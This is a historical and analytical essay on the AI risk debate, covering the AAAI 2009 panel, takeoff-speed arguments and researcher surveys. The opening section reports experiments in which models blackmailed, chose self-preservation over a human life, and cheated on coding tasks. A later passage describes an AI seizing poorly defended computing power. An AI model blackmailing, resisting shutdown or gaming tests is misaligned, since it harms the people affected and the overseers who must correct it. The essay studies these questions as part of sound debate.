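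By then, such tests existed. The book's online appendix lists cases that Yudkowsky and Soares took as support, and Barnett and colleagues examined them. Claude Opus 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had schemed and resorted to blackmail. In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed, several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves. An earlier Claude model had regularly cheated on programming tasks. Barnett and colleagues did not deny any of this, but replied that the behaviour was rare and was human rather than alien. People blackmail others and try to preserve themselves, and these models had learned from what people write.

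The book's thesis depends heavily on whether the behaviour is alien, but Omohundro's hardly does. In 2008 he predicted that a goal-directed machine would resist being switched off unless its designers took precautions, and he used a robot that only played chess as an example. Barnett and colleagues were asking for predictions of this kind about ordinary systems, and something like what Omohundro predicted has now happened in an experiment. The list doesn't show why, however. A model might protect itself because it has worked out that it can't finish its task once it is off, which is Omohundro's mechanism, or because it is continuing a familiar kind of story about a threatened machine. The second explanation would support Barnett's view of where such behaviour comes from, but it wouldn't make the behaviour less dangerous to the person in the scenario.

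Goertzel's distinction applies to these experiments too. Researchers can construct a scenario that shows a model will sometimes choose self-preservation over a human life, but this doesn't show how often a model would face that choice in ordinary use, or whether a more capable successor would choose self-preservation more often. In 2010 the Institute's circle had only an argument that machines might behave this way. By the end of 2025 researchers had seen them do it, but neither Yudkowsky and Soares nor their critics had supplied the evidence needed to move from "might" to "probably".

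The comments under the 2025 essay contain older evidence that would have been useful in the original dispute. A reader who wanted to deny Yudkowsky credit for foreseeing how modern AI would misbehave pointed to a 1998 experiment with a simulated bicycle. The researchers rewarded the program for riding towards a target but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles, collecting the reward on each lap. In 2004 another team rewarded a Lego robot for staying on a track. It learned to drive back and forth along a straight stretch without ever completing the circuit. These cases show that Yudkowsky wasn't the first to notice the problem, but also that laboratory researchers had found it difficult to specify what they wanted years before Goertzel's essay, even with machines far too simple to endanger anybody.

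## Whether AI could improve itself suddenly

Two of the four premises in Goertzel's reconstruction depended on a hard takeoff, which would leave people no time to correct a machine's flaws. Benjamin Kuipers, an AI researcher at the University of Michigan, found the prospect frightening on some days. In *What about the Singularity?*, he imagined his laboratory building a human-level AI around noon on a Friday and everyone leaving to celebrate without shutting down the computers. He estimated that electronics were six to eight orders of magnitude faster than the brain. Even at the lower figure, the machine would have done nearly 8,000 years of thinking by 9 a.m. on Monday.

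Most of the prominent technologists who commented on the idea in 2008 did not expect AI to improve itself suddenly, and few explained why. Whether it could depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next one.

### How feedback can fizzle or explode

Suppose researchers use an AI to help design its successor, and it takes them a year to double the AI's ability. The second doubling requires adding twice as much ability, but they now have a better AI to help. If the better AI makes research twice as fast, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes a year. If it speeds research up by less, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if it speeds research up by more, each takes less time.

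| Effect of each doubling on the speed of research | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as fast | 12 months | 16 months | 21 months | 28 months |
| 2 times as fast | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3 times as fast | 12 months | 8 months | 5.3 months | 3.6 months |

In the top row, progress keeps slowing but never stops. The middle row is exponential growth. In the bottom row, the doublings shrink so quickly that, in theory, an infinite number of them fit into three years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion this way, as ability going to infinity in finite time. It quotes Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines, and replies that it might not, because the difficulty of finding new ideas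 may grow faster than the machines' ability to find them. Economists have measured something like the top row in older industries, from farming to semiconductors, where progress has stayed steady only because more and more people worked on it.

An explosion also doesn't have to be sudden. If each doubling made research 2.1 times as fast, the process would still run away in theory, but it would take 21 years. A hard takeoff needs feedback that stays well above the break-even point through many doublings. Its speed also depends on how long each round takes, which *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models as the delay before an improvement leads to better research. If a round takes three months, no amount of feedback will produce a takeoff in an afternoon, unless a single improvement is enough to cause it.

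### What technologists told IEEE Spectrum

In June 2008 IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the main professional body for electrical engineers, published a special report on the singularity. IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture*, the editor's introduction, explains that most of the invited authors had not publicly taken a side before. The magazine also asked ten well-known people for their opinions. IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008) contains these answers:

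| Who | Answer |
|---|---|
| Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist | Possible some day, but doubtful in the next couple of centuries. The highest sentient beings on the planet would then no longer be human. |
| Jeff Hawkins, founder of Palm Computing and Numenta | Never, if it means machines rapidly designing better machines. Exponential growth runs out of resources. |
| John Casti, builder of computer simulations | Scientifically sound, with only the timing in doubt. Humans would lose their supremacy, and the two species would part ways. |
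| T. J. Rodgers, head of Cypress Semiconductor | Does not believe in it. As with extraterrestrial life, we would have seen it by now. |
| Eric Hahn, software entrepreneur | An exciting problem, but better health and education for existing people would achieve more. |
| Gordon Bell, Microsoft Research | Basically supports the idea, but has trouble seeing the specific steps that would get there. |
| Steven Pinker, psychologist | Not the slightest reason to believe in it. People also imagined domed cities and commuting by jet-pack. |
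| Gordon Moore, co-founder of Intel | Unlikely, at least for a long time. Human evolution involved much more than intellect, such as the use of fingers. |
| Jim Fruchterman, head of the non-profit company Benetech | Plausible, in that the rate of technological change will shift in a major way. |
| Esther Dyson, investor | More interested in a singularity that comes from biology. |

A post on a blog about biology in science fiction, also called *The Singularity* (2008), noted that only Casti, Hahn and Fruchterman expected the event within 70 years. It collected opinions from eminent people, several of whom had never worked on AI, so the count is weak evidence and their reasons are more useful. Moore admitted that he didn't know why he felt sceptical, and his point about fingers is irrelevant to an intelligence explosion, since a machine doesn't need fingers to write a better learning program.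 Rodgers applied an odd test to something nobody claimed had happened yet. Pinker was right that a vivid picture of the future isn't evidence for it, and that processing power alone doesn't solve problems, but he didn't address the mechanism Good had proposed.

Hawkins did address sudden self-improvement. He thought people might quickly build machines more intelligent than themselves, but he denied that runaway growth would follow. He argued that intelligence comes largely from experience and training, and that growth uses up matter, energy and time. He was describing the top row of the table. Intel seems to have been more open to the subject than Moore, who used to work there. Wood heard its chief technology officer, Justin Rattner, give a talk called "Countdown to Singularity" at the Singularity Summit that October.

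Very few of the contributors mentioned danger. Hofstadter and Casti both expected people to lose their place at the top, but neither told Spectrum's readers that anyone would be hurt. Hahn said he wasn't worried about the machines in films like *The Matrix*. The introduction mentions the idea of humans as prey in a single line and attributes it to science fiction writers. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticized the extrapolations behind the singularity. None of the ten people polled took up the Institute's argument that a machine could be dangerous without hating anybody. Hofstadter was blunter in an interview published the same month. According to Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* (2008), he thought that Kurzweil's ideas, if they came to pass, "certainly would spell the end of human life". He doubted that this would happen for centuries, but he thought it would be terrible.

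People who were trying to build AGI expected it sooner. At AGI-09, a research conference held near Washington in March 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 attendees. Most expected human-level AI within decades, though they disagreed strongly about the timing and order of particular milestones. The sample was tiny, and because it was drawn from people who had chosen to attend an AGI conference, it probably left out those who thought the project hopeless. One of the three who ran the survey was also building an AGI himself.

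### Stages or hours

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the only contributor to the special report who argued at length against both a sudden takeoff and the fear of it. He had made the case the year before in a keynote at the Singularity Summit. IEET's *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* says he suggested that the singularity would be a period rather than an event. In *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot*, Brooks (2008) repeated that powerful AI would not come from a technological "big bang".

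He argued that people are machines made of biomolecules, so it should be possible in principle to reproduce what they do in silicon and steel. But a true AGI would need the object recognition of a two-year-old child, the language of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. Getting there might take ten years or a hundred, and he strongly suspected that it wouldn't happen before 2030. Along the way, companies would sell successive generations of slightly more intelligent machines. He allowed that some kind of AGI might already exist unnoticed on Google's servers, and asked Peter Norvig of Google, who told him that the company had seen nothing like it.

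Brooks then claimed that people need not fear their machines, because they would put the same technology into their own heads and bodies and so always stay ahead. This doesn't follow from gradual progress, and Horgan's description of brain surgery in the same issue of Spectrum is good reason to doubt it. Connecting a brain to a computer in 2008 meant drilling holes in the skull and inserting electrodes, at the risk of infection and brain damage. Anyone can install a better program on a computer in minutes, and Brooks gave no reason why surgery on people should keep up with that.

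Brooks later became more pessimistic about the date, writing on his website that he suspected human-level AI would take hundreds of years. The title of IEEE Spectrum's second round of opinions, *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), suggests that the experts were no closer to agreement after nine years of progress.

Vinge, who had the last word in the 2008 issue, argued for a fast transition. His *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005) had distinguished between soft and hard takeoffs. A soft takeoff takes years, and people may argue about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff takes less than a hundred hours, and in his notes Vinge considered it "a Very Bad Thing". Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes his description of how a hard takeoff might happen. A research group is trying variations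 on a general theory when one experiment finally works, and the result transforms the world "in just a matter of hours".

His two reasons were the Slammer worm, a malicious program that had spread across the internet in minutes in 2003, and the rise of humans. Vinge had explained in his 1993 essay that animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials even faster might leave people as far behind as people had left the animals.

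Neither of Vinge's reasons supports a timescale of hours. Slammer copied itself unchanged onto computers that were already connected, which shows how fast a finished program could spread but not how fast it could become more intelligent. The rise of humans was quick only by the standards of evolution. Vinge's scenario also depends less on feedback than it seems to, because most of the improvement comes from one lucky experiment. He kept his predicted dates, and in July 2010 he still thought the singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the fairly near future.

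Steve Hsu, a physicist who read the special issue, came to the opposite conclusion from the same evolutionary history. In *The Singularity, AI and IEEE*, Hsu (2008) was confident that there would be no singularity in his lifetime. He argued that people who compared computers with brains considered only how much computing it takes to run a brain and forgot how much evolution had used to find the design. A commenter pointed out that the last part of the search, from early apelike ancestors to Kant and Einstein, had taken only about two million years. Hsu agreed and thought this supported him, since the hard work must have been done earlier, in the brains of monkeys and even insects. But if that is right, his argument for a late arrival is also a reason to expect a rather abrupt one, because AI could make slow progress for a long time and then cover the final distance quickly.

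### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The fullest argument about takeoff took place on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" refers to an AI improving itself very quickly. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, so this was a dispute among people who took AI danger seriously.

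Hanson opened on 12 November with a story about an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that improve one another in a tight circle. It plans to keep the improvements to itself, use each version to build the next, and emerge only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that at most three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy: humans displacing chimps, farmers displacing hunters, and industry displacing farming.

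Hanson then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and who led a skilled team that spent years doing so. In 1968 they showed an audience in San Francisco the first computer mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. If any small group was going to pull far ahead of the rest of the world by improving its own tools, Hanson thought, it should have been this one. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a look at modern software would have saved them, because tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

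This is why the sharing of innovations mattered so much to Hanson. In his fourth post he listed conditions that make the winner of a technological race more or less dominant. The leader cannot get far ahead if competitors can watch and copy one another, share standards, or need each other's products. One form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of its rivals on Earth, but the inventors of farming and industry gained much less over their neighbours. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had come to leak more easily, and he expected it to keep leaking.

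Hanson expected life to change a great deal. In *Economics of the singularity*, his article in the Spectrum issue, Hanson (2008) foresaw billions of "brainy bugbots" packed into skyscrapers and doing the knowledge work. He could accept very fast change if it was spread across an economy, but he objected to the idea that one small team, or one machine, would get it all.

Yudkowsky first replied that Hanson had chosen the wrong precedents. Farming "sets too low a standard", he wrote, for something on the scale of the first animal brains or human brains. He asked how Engelbart differed from the two earlier cases in which a takeover of the world had succeeded, and said he didn't mean farming or industry. The LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* gives two of his reasons for expecting a hard takeoff. One is that a small genetic difference between chimps and humans produced a huge difference in ability,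 so a small improvement to an AI's design might do the same. The other is that a large stock of resources may be lying unused until something is intelligent enough to take them. In the debate he gave the example of all the poorly defended computing power on the internet, which an AI could seize and then defend against other AIs.

He accepted every factor on Hanson's list but wanted to add "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He focused mostly on this and on the advantage that winners carry into the next round, and he thought recursivity explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. Engelbart's team kept improving their tools, but their brains, which did the hard part of the work, stayed the same. An AI that redesigns its own program would be improving the part that does the designing.

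Hanson answered that he wasn't sure he understood "recursivity", and that he didn't see why AIs should build on their wins any more than human teams with tools do. That exchange, four days into a debate of dozens of posts, contained the whole disagreement. Hanson wanted Yudkowsky to explain why this case would be different in terms that already explained past growth. Yudkowsky thought past growth could not provide that explanation, because people with unchanged brains had always been part of the loop. They also misunderstood each other on simpler matters. Hanson used "friendliness" to mean whether a winner would dominate everyone else. Yudkowsky objected that he used the word for what a mind ultimately values, and that a mind more powerful than all the others could still be friendly. Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence.

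Hanson's closing posts included "What Core Argument?", and Yudkowsky's included "What I Think, If Not Why". They debated again in person in 2011, and in 2013 Yudkowsky wrote a long technical report on the economics of an intelligence explosion.

Hanson was right to ask for more than an analogy. His three transitions are very little to go on, but Yudkowsky's two are less, and neither of Yudkowsky's involved a mind deliberately rewriting itself. Yet we can't infer from Hanson's precedents what happens once people are no longer the slow part of the process, which is what the warning was about. To get further, they would have needed to measure how much a better AI speeds up the making of the next one, but in 2008 there was nothing to measure.

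### Measuring the feedback

There is now. In September 2026 Cunningham and his co-authors, nine economists in all, tried to work out which row of the table AI research is in. In the loop they study, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps people find better algorithms. They ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stood still. By their calculation, it would do so if three quantities multiplied together come to more than one:

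1. *The return to research.* In recent years the efficiency of AI algorithms has roughly tripled each year, while researchers and computing power have grown about as fast. Growth in one divided by growth in the other gives a return of about 1.
2. *The effect of better AI on research.* This is how much more research gets done when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines the results of many tests.
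3. *The effect of better algorithms on AI.* From past models, the authors take a value of about 6.5, which means that tripling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about seven points to the index.

The second quantity therefore has to be more than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15 percent a point. The estimate, based on what engineers report about their own productivity, is around 9 percent since coding agents appeared. Seven gains of 15 percent would multiply research nearly threefold, enough to bring about the next tripling, but seven of 9 percent would not quite double it. On these numbers, the feedback speeds up research but can't sustain an acceleration by itself.

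That conclusion is fragile. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold. In the same calculation, that figure lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, which AI research has already passed. Other evidence raises the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run its own coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may be growing much faster than the paper assumes, with a lower return on that effort. Two of the paper's authors work at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. In a note it published (METR 2026), they describe an earlier calibration as very loose and say they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

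The feedback seems to be getting stronger. Technical workers surveyed by METR put their gains from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold gain for one of its models in 2026. Its engineers were also merging about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. These figures are mostly people's impressions of their own work, and merging more code does not mean making proportionally more discoveries. On tests of AI research, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but often failed at complex debugging.

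Cunningham and colleagues also explain how an acceleration could start and then stop. AI may be good at improving only some of the algorithms that a model depends on. Software that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can at most double in efficiency, and the parts that AI can't improve then limit further progress. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an AI to a robot that helps to pick apples, in response to the complaint that AI only takes the low-hanging fruit. Shortages of data, or of computing power for experiments, could have the same effect. This remains the best reason to doubt a runaway, and it is close to what Hawkins told Spectrum in 2008 about experience and resources.

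Moore's objection has held up less well. The loop needs AI that is good at improving algorithms, and it could speed up without AI getting much better at most other work, including manual tasks. The model also includes Hanson's economy-wide growth as a separate loop, expected to be slower, in which AI earns money that pays for more computing power and data.

So far, AI has developed much more as Brooks predicted, with each generation slightly better than the last, than as Vinge imagined, with an experiment that transforms the world in hours. No figure in the 2026 work supports a takeoff in hours or days. But Pinker's claim that there was not the slightest reason to believe in a singularity looks too strong, because the feedback Good's argument relied on now exists and economists are trying to measure it. The companies building these systems also take the old worry seriously. Anthropic's *When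 AI builds itself* acknowledges that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control.

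## The AI researchers' panel of 2008–09

In 2008 AI researchers had no agreed answer to people who warned of an intelligence explosion. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of AAAI, thought they needed one. He set up the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. He later said that "sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement", because talk of intelligent machines was growing and some people were very concerned.

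Under the terms of reference, which are still on AAAI's website, the members were to respond to concerns about losing control of intelligent machines, separate the "myths and potential realities" in people's anxieties, and consider whether researchers needed guidelines. The terms listed Good, Vinge, Isaac Asimov's robot stories and popular films as sources of the concern, but not Yudkowsky, Omohundro or Bostrom.

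The panel had 25 members, including the two chairs, and nearly all were well-known AI researchers. Sebastian Thrun had led the work on the driverless car Stanley. Tom Mitchell taught machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, and Andrew Ng would later run AI research at the Chinese search company Baidu. David McAllester, whose work had influenced the algorithms in Deep Blue, led a subgroup on the pace of progress and the control of AI. Milind Tambe led another on disruptive advances in the nearer term, and David Waltz a third on ethics and law.

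Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who had just published a book on how to build machines that can make moral decisions, remarked in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that nobody from the machine ethics community had attended. Nobody who had written the main warnings was on the list of participants either. A scientific society can reasonably ask its own members what they think, but this panel was supposed to respond to an argument, and it would have helped to include somebody who could explain which version needed a response.

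### Asilomar, again

After several months of emails and phone calls, 19 of the members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, the technique of moving genetic material between organisms. They had already halted some experiments because they were worried about biohazards, and the meeting produced guidelines that allowed the work to continue.

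In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) said they chose the site because it was a fabulous place for a reflective meeting and because they wanted to recall the biologists' sense of social responsibility. They also hoped to produce a report as crisp and easy to digest as the one from 1975. Otherwise they thought the two situations were very different. The biologists had urgently needed to deal with a sudden new ability, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful" progress, which its own researchers openly called disappointing. Horvitz and Selman suggested that any sense of urgency about AI was among non-experts, who could read Kurzweil's book and would soon be able to watch a film of it.

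The panel's calm depended heavily on the state of AI in 2009. Progress had fallen short of the field's predictions for fifty years, so researchers had good reason to doubt that a surprising advance was near. But slow progress is evidence about when powerful AI will arrive, and the Singularity Institute's warning was mostly about what would happen after that.

### The interim report

Six of the panellists joined the chairs for an hour-long public briefing in Pasadena on 15 July 2009, at the main international AI conference, according to IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). Horvitz and Selman published their interim report, only a few pages long, in August.

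The panel's chairs described two kinds of popular belief about AI. Some people expected utopia, and the chairs gave Kurzweil as the main example. Others expected catastrophe because of novels and films about robots that got out of control. The panel was "overall skeptical" of both. It doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion or a "coming singularity", or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale.

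The chairs attributed the optimism to Kurzweil by name but traced the fear only to fiction. The panel's members had reviewed earlier writings on the intelligence explosion and may well have read Omohundro or Yudkowsky, but the report doesn't address Omohundro's argument about drives. Readers can't tell whether the panel found a flaw in that argument or never discussed it.

McAllester's subgroup proposed outreach to tell people about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and the reasons for scientists' "overall comfort". It also wanted to turn attention back to shorter-term challenges. In the same part of the report, the chairs described a shared sense that researchers should find better ways to understand and verify what complex computer systems might do, to "minimize unexpected outcomes". Some panellists wanted more work on defining an intelligence explosion and distinguishing its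 possible forms, which the chairs expected to improve people's understanding of how likely those forms were.

The call for verification is easy to reconcile with the scepticism. An airline can think that engine failure is unlikely and still inspect its engines, and better ways to check a program's behaviour would be useful in a hospital even if no machine ever redesigned itself. The panel's proposal to tell the public that an intelligence explosion was improbable is harder to reconcile with some members' request for research into what one was and which forms of it were possible. If researchers had yet to work that out, they weren't in a good position to tell the public it was improbable.

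The wording suggests a compromise among people who disagreed. "Some panelists" wanted the definition, "the group" suggested the outreach, and the scepticism was "overall". The chairs also did not say what they meant by a low likelihood. It could have meant one chance in a million or one in twenty, and a one-in-twenty chance of losing control of AI would have been reason for considerable alarm.

### "Scientists Worry"

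Most people who heard of the panel read about it in a newspaper. John Markoff's New York Times story, *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), appeared on 25 July, shortly before the interim report. He described researchers who were "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and were debating whether to limit some research. A photograph showed a robot plugging itself into a wall socket, captioned "Servant now, master later?"

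The article was more careful than its headline. Markoff reported that the researchers "generally discounted" highly centralised superintelligence and the idea that intelligence might arise by itself on the internet, and that they thought machines like the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* were a long way off. They were concerned about robots that can kill without a human operator, about jobs, and about criminals, and asked what a criminal could do with a speech system that could pass for a human being.

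So the headline attributed to the scientists a worry that most of them had dismissed. But Markoff didn't invent the alarm. The panel did discuss how to steer research away from a "technological catastrophe", and Horvitz suggested that some of the work might belong in a high-security laboratory. Neither idea appears in the interim report a few weeks later, where the chairs emphasised the members' "deep enthusiasm and optimism". Someone who read only the newspaper would have thought the field was frightened, while the report alone gave the impression that it was content. In this case at least, an editor who wanted readers did more to exaggerate the danger than the Singularity Institute did.

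Horvitz also gave Markoff the most quoted remark of the affair. He said that something new had happened in the past five to eight years. "Technologists are replacing religion", he said, and their ideas resembled the Rapture, the Christian belief that God will carry the faithful up to heaven at the end of the world. The remark comes just after a passage contrasting Joy's fears with Kurzweil's hopes, so Horvitz may have had both in mind. But the Rapture is good news for believers, so it fits Kurzweil's promise of near-immortality much better than a warning that a badly designed machine might kill everyone.

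Markoff also spoke to Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting and later won a Nobel Prize in chemistry. Berg advised scientists to talk to the public early, because once the sides become entrenched, as happened with genetically modified food, "people talk right past each other". The advice was good, but the panel's plan for outreach followed only half of it, because telling worried people why experts are comfortable starts the conversation from one side. Sixteen years later, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) described an online debate that had begun to turn tribal, with insults such as "doomer" and "accelerationist".

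Mitchell told Markoff that he went into the meeting optimistic and thinking that Joy's and Kurzweil's predictions were far off. He said the meeting changed his mind, though not about superintelligence, and made him want to speak out about how much personal data companies collect.

### The grounds nobody published

On LessWrong, the first complaint about the interim report came from a reader who quoted its passage about the "overall comfort of scientists" and had yet to see the rationale the panel had promised to share. Another reader later wrote to McAllester to ask whether there had been any progress. According to that reader, who had permission to share the answer, McAllester replied that many people had supported the wording, but that he personally thought nobody should dismiss an "AI chain reaction" in the next few decades and that he was trying his hardest to make it happen.

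That remark is odd coming from the chair of the subgroup on control, but it agrees with what McAllester said elsewhere. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a survey of the field by a blogger sympathetic to the warnings, quotes a post from McAllester's own blog. He wrote that it was prudent to consider Friendly AI because nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive. He expected the early stages of AGI to be safe and, like Goertzel, wanted to use them for experiments. A newspaper article quoted in the same survey reports that he called the singularity inevitable and "incredibly dangerous". Horvitz also expressed less certainty than the panel's report. In an interview he compared the idea of a virtual receptionist taking over the world to a kite evolving into a 747, but when the interviewer asked whether the singularity was ridiculous, he said no, and that he had mixed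 feelings.

The Institute's supporters couldn't find a document that set out the panel's case against worrying, just as Goertzel couldn't find one that set out the Institute's case for expecting disaster. The panel's omission is perhaps worse, because its members had the field's authority and had said they would explain their reasoning.

No final report seems to have appeared. In August 2009 the chairs wrote that it "has not yet been issued", and that sentence remained when a scholarly collection reprinted their text in 2012 as Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*. The reprint may just have preserved an old sentence, but AAAI's page on the panel still links only to the chairs' report, the slides from Pasadena and Markoff's story.

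The 2012 reprint included replies from Itamar Arel, an AI researcher, and Vinge. Arel thought the report reflected the field's disappointment at waiting so long for a breakthrough, which he believed might still come fairly soon. He described "deep machine learning", then a small specialism, as promising, and warned that dismissing human-level AI might prove a historical mistake "of epic proportions". Vinge agreed with much of the report, especially the part about helping people and machines work together. He didn't think anyone needed to "cry in the wilderness" about the Singularity, since more and more people would work on it anyway, mostly for happy reasons.

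### What changed the researchers' minds

By 2013 the people missing from Asilomar had begun to get invitations. At that year's international AI conference, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who had co-written the field's standard textbook, chaired a session on what would happen if AI succeeded. Bryson (2013), in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, listed the other speakers as herself, a former AAAI president, Thrun, and Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute. She remembered the discussion as "intense but cordial".

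Selman described the change in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel. He recalled that in 2009 most members had thought AI needed careful study but no urgent action. The warnings came from outside the field, and the researchers found them "too alarmist" and perhaps "over-hyped". Since then, he wrote, sentiment had changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers.

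Selman's main reason was that machines had begun to see and hear. For decades researchers had written programs that could reason and plan, assuming that something else would handle perception. The self-driving car Stanley had crossed the desert in 2005 without recognising much of what was around it. Once neural networks could turn pictures and sound into information that other programs could use, all the older techniques became much more useful. The basic ideas behind those networks dated from the 1980s but had lacked enough data and computing power. Selman noted that nobody had predicted this, and that many researchers had given up on neural networks.

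None of these reasons concerns Yudkowsky's or Omohundro's argument. Selman reported that AI had started to work, not that anyone had found a better case for thinking an AI would resist shutdown. The researchers had judged the warnings alarmist mainly because the machines seemed far away, and they took the warnings more seriously when the machines came closer. That is a sensible way to decide what to work on this year, but a poor way to decide whether a warning is sound. The "overall comfort" of 2009 was therefore partly a forecast about the speed of progress, made by experts who did not foresee the advance that was about to transform their field.

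Horvitz helped to start the panel's institutional successor, Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which is meant to repeat the exercise every few years for a century. Barbara Grosz of Harvard, who had been on the panel, presented the 2009 panel as the study's origin in a 2015 talk, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. The findings she listed included "differences of opinion within AI community" about loss of control, but she didn't mention any overall comfort.

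### Dissenters and polls

Other members stayed sceptical. By 2015 journalists regularly went to Ng when they wanted an expert to dismiss the fears of Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking. The Slate Star Codex post complained that they always quoted the same few researchers, and it listed eminent ones who were worried. It selected them for their strong views, so the list shows only that such researchers existed. More usefully, the post pointed out that most people worried about AI risk agreed with two points the sceptics kept making, that human-level AI was nowhere in sight and that a ban on research would be idiotic.

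Oren Etzioni, another panel member, tried to settle the matter with a poll in 2016. Bostrom had relied on earlier surveys of experts in his book *Superintelligence*. One of them, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), found that the median respondent gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040 to 2050. Etzioni asked researchers only when they expected superintelligence, and 67.5 percent chose "more than 25 years". He called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and published the result under a headline saying experts didn't consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity.

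Russell had been one of Etzioni's respondents and was displeased to be counted among the unworried. He had answered "more than 25 years" but was worried all the same. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked about threats, and that the same data would have supported a headline saying that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. Müller and Bostrom's survey included a question about outcomes, and more than half of its respondents gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be bad for humanity.

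Dafoe and Russell were right about the poll. A person who expects a flood in thirty years may still want a dam, but Etzioni, like the panel before him, had treated a distant date as a reason for comfort. Their 15 percent figure needs care, though, because it combines "on balance bad" with "existential catastrophe", so someone who mainly feared unemployment would have been counted in it. They were also not neutral, since Allan Dafoe was a research associate at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which mentioned this when it publicised the exchange. Etzioni replied graciously and apologised for having quoted an anonymous colleague who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he maintained that scientists should judge statements about risk by data.

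In 2023 AI experts and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This public message was very different from the outreach the panel had proposed. But the statement includes no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1 percent could have signed it in good conscience.

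The largest attempt to quantify researchers' opinions is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Respondents to one question estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median estimate was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent.

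The latest round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in a Hungarian business newspaper, the median had risen to 10 percent and the mean to 18.3 percent. In the 2016 survey, respondents' median date for an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. By the latest round, it had moved to 2042.

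There are several reasons not to lean too hard on these figures:

- AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 researchers and could use answers from 1,580, or about 8 percent. Those who bothered to reply may be more worried than the rest, or less.
- The doubling of the median looks more dramatic than it is. People answer such questions in round numbers, and across all versions of the question only 51 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or more. If a few of them had answered lower, the median would have fallen below 10.
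- Wording matters enormously. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, instead of every task, the date moved from 2042 to 2098.
- Who answers also matters. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), researchers put a version of the extinction question to people who had come to an event on the subject at Harvard, and the average answer before it began was about 50 percent.

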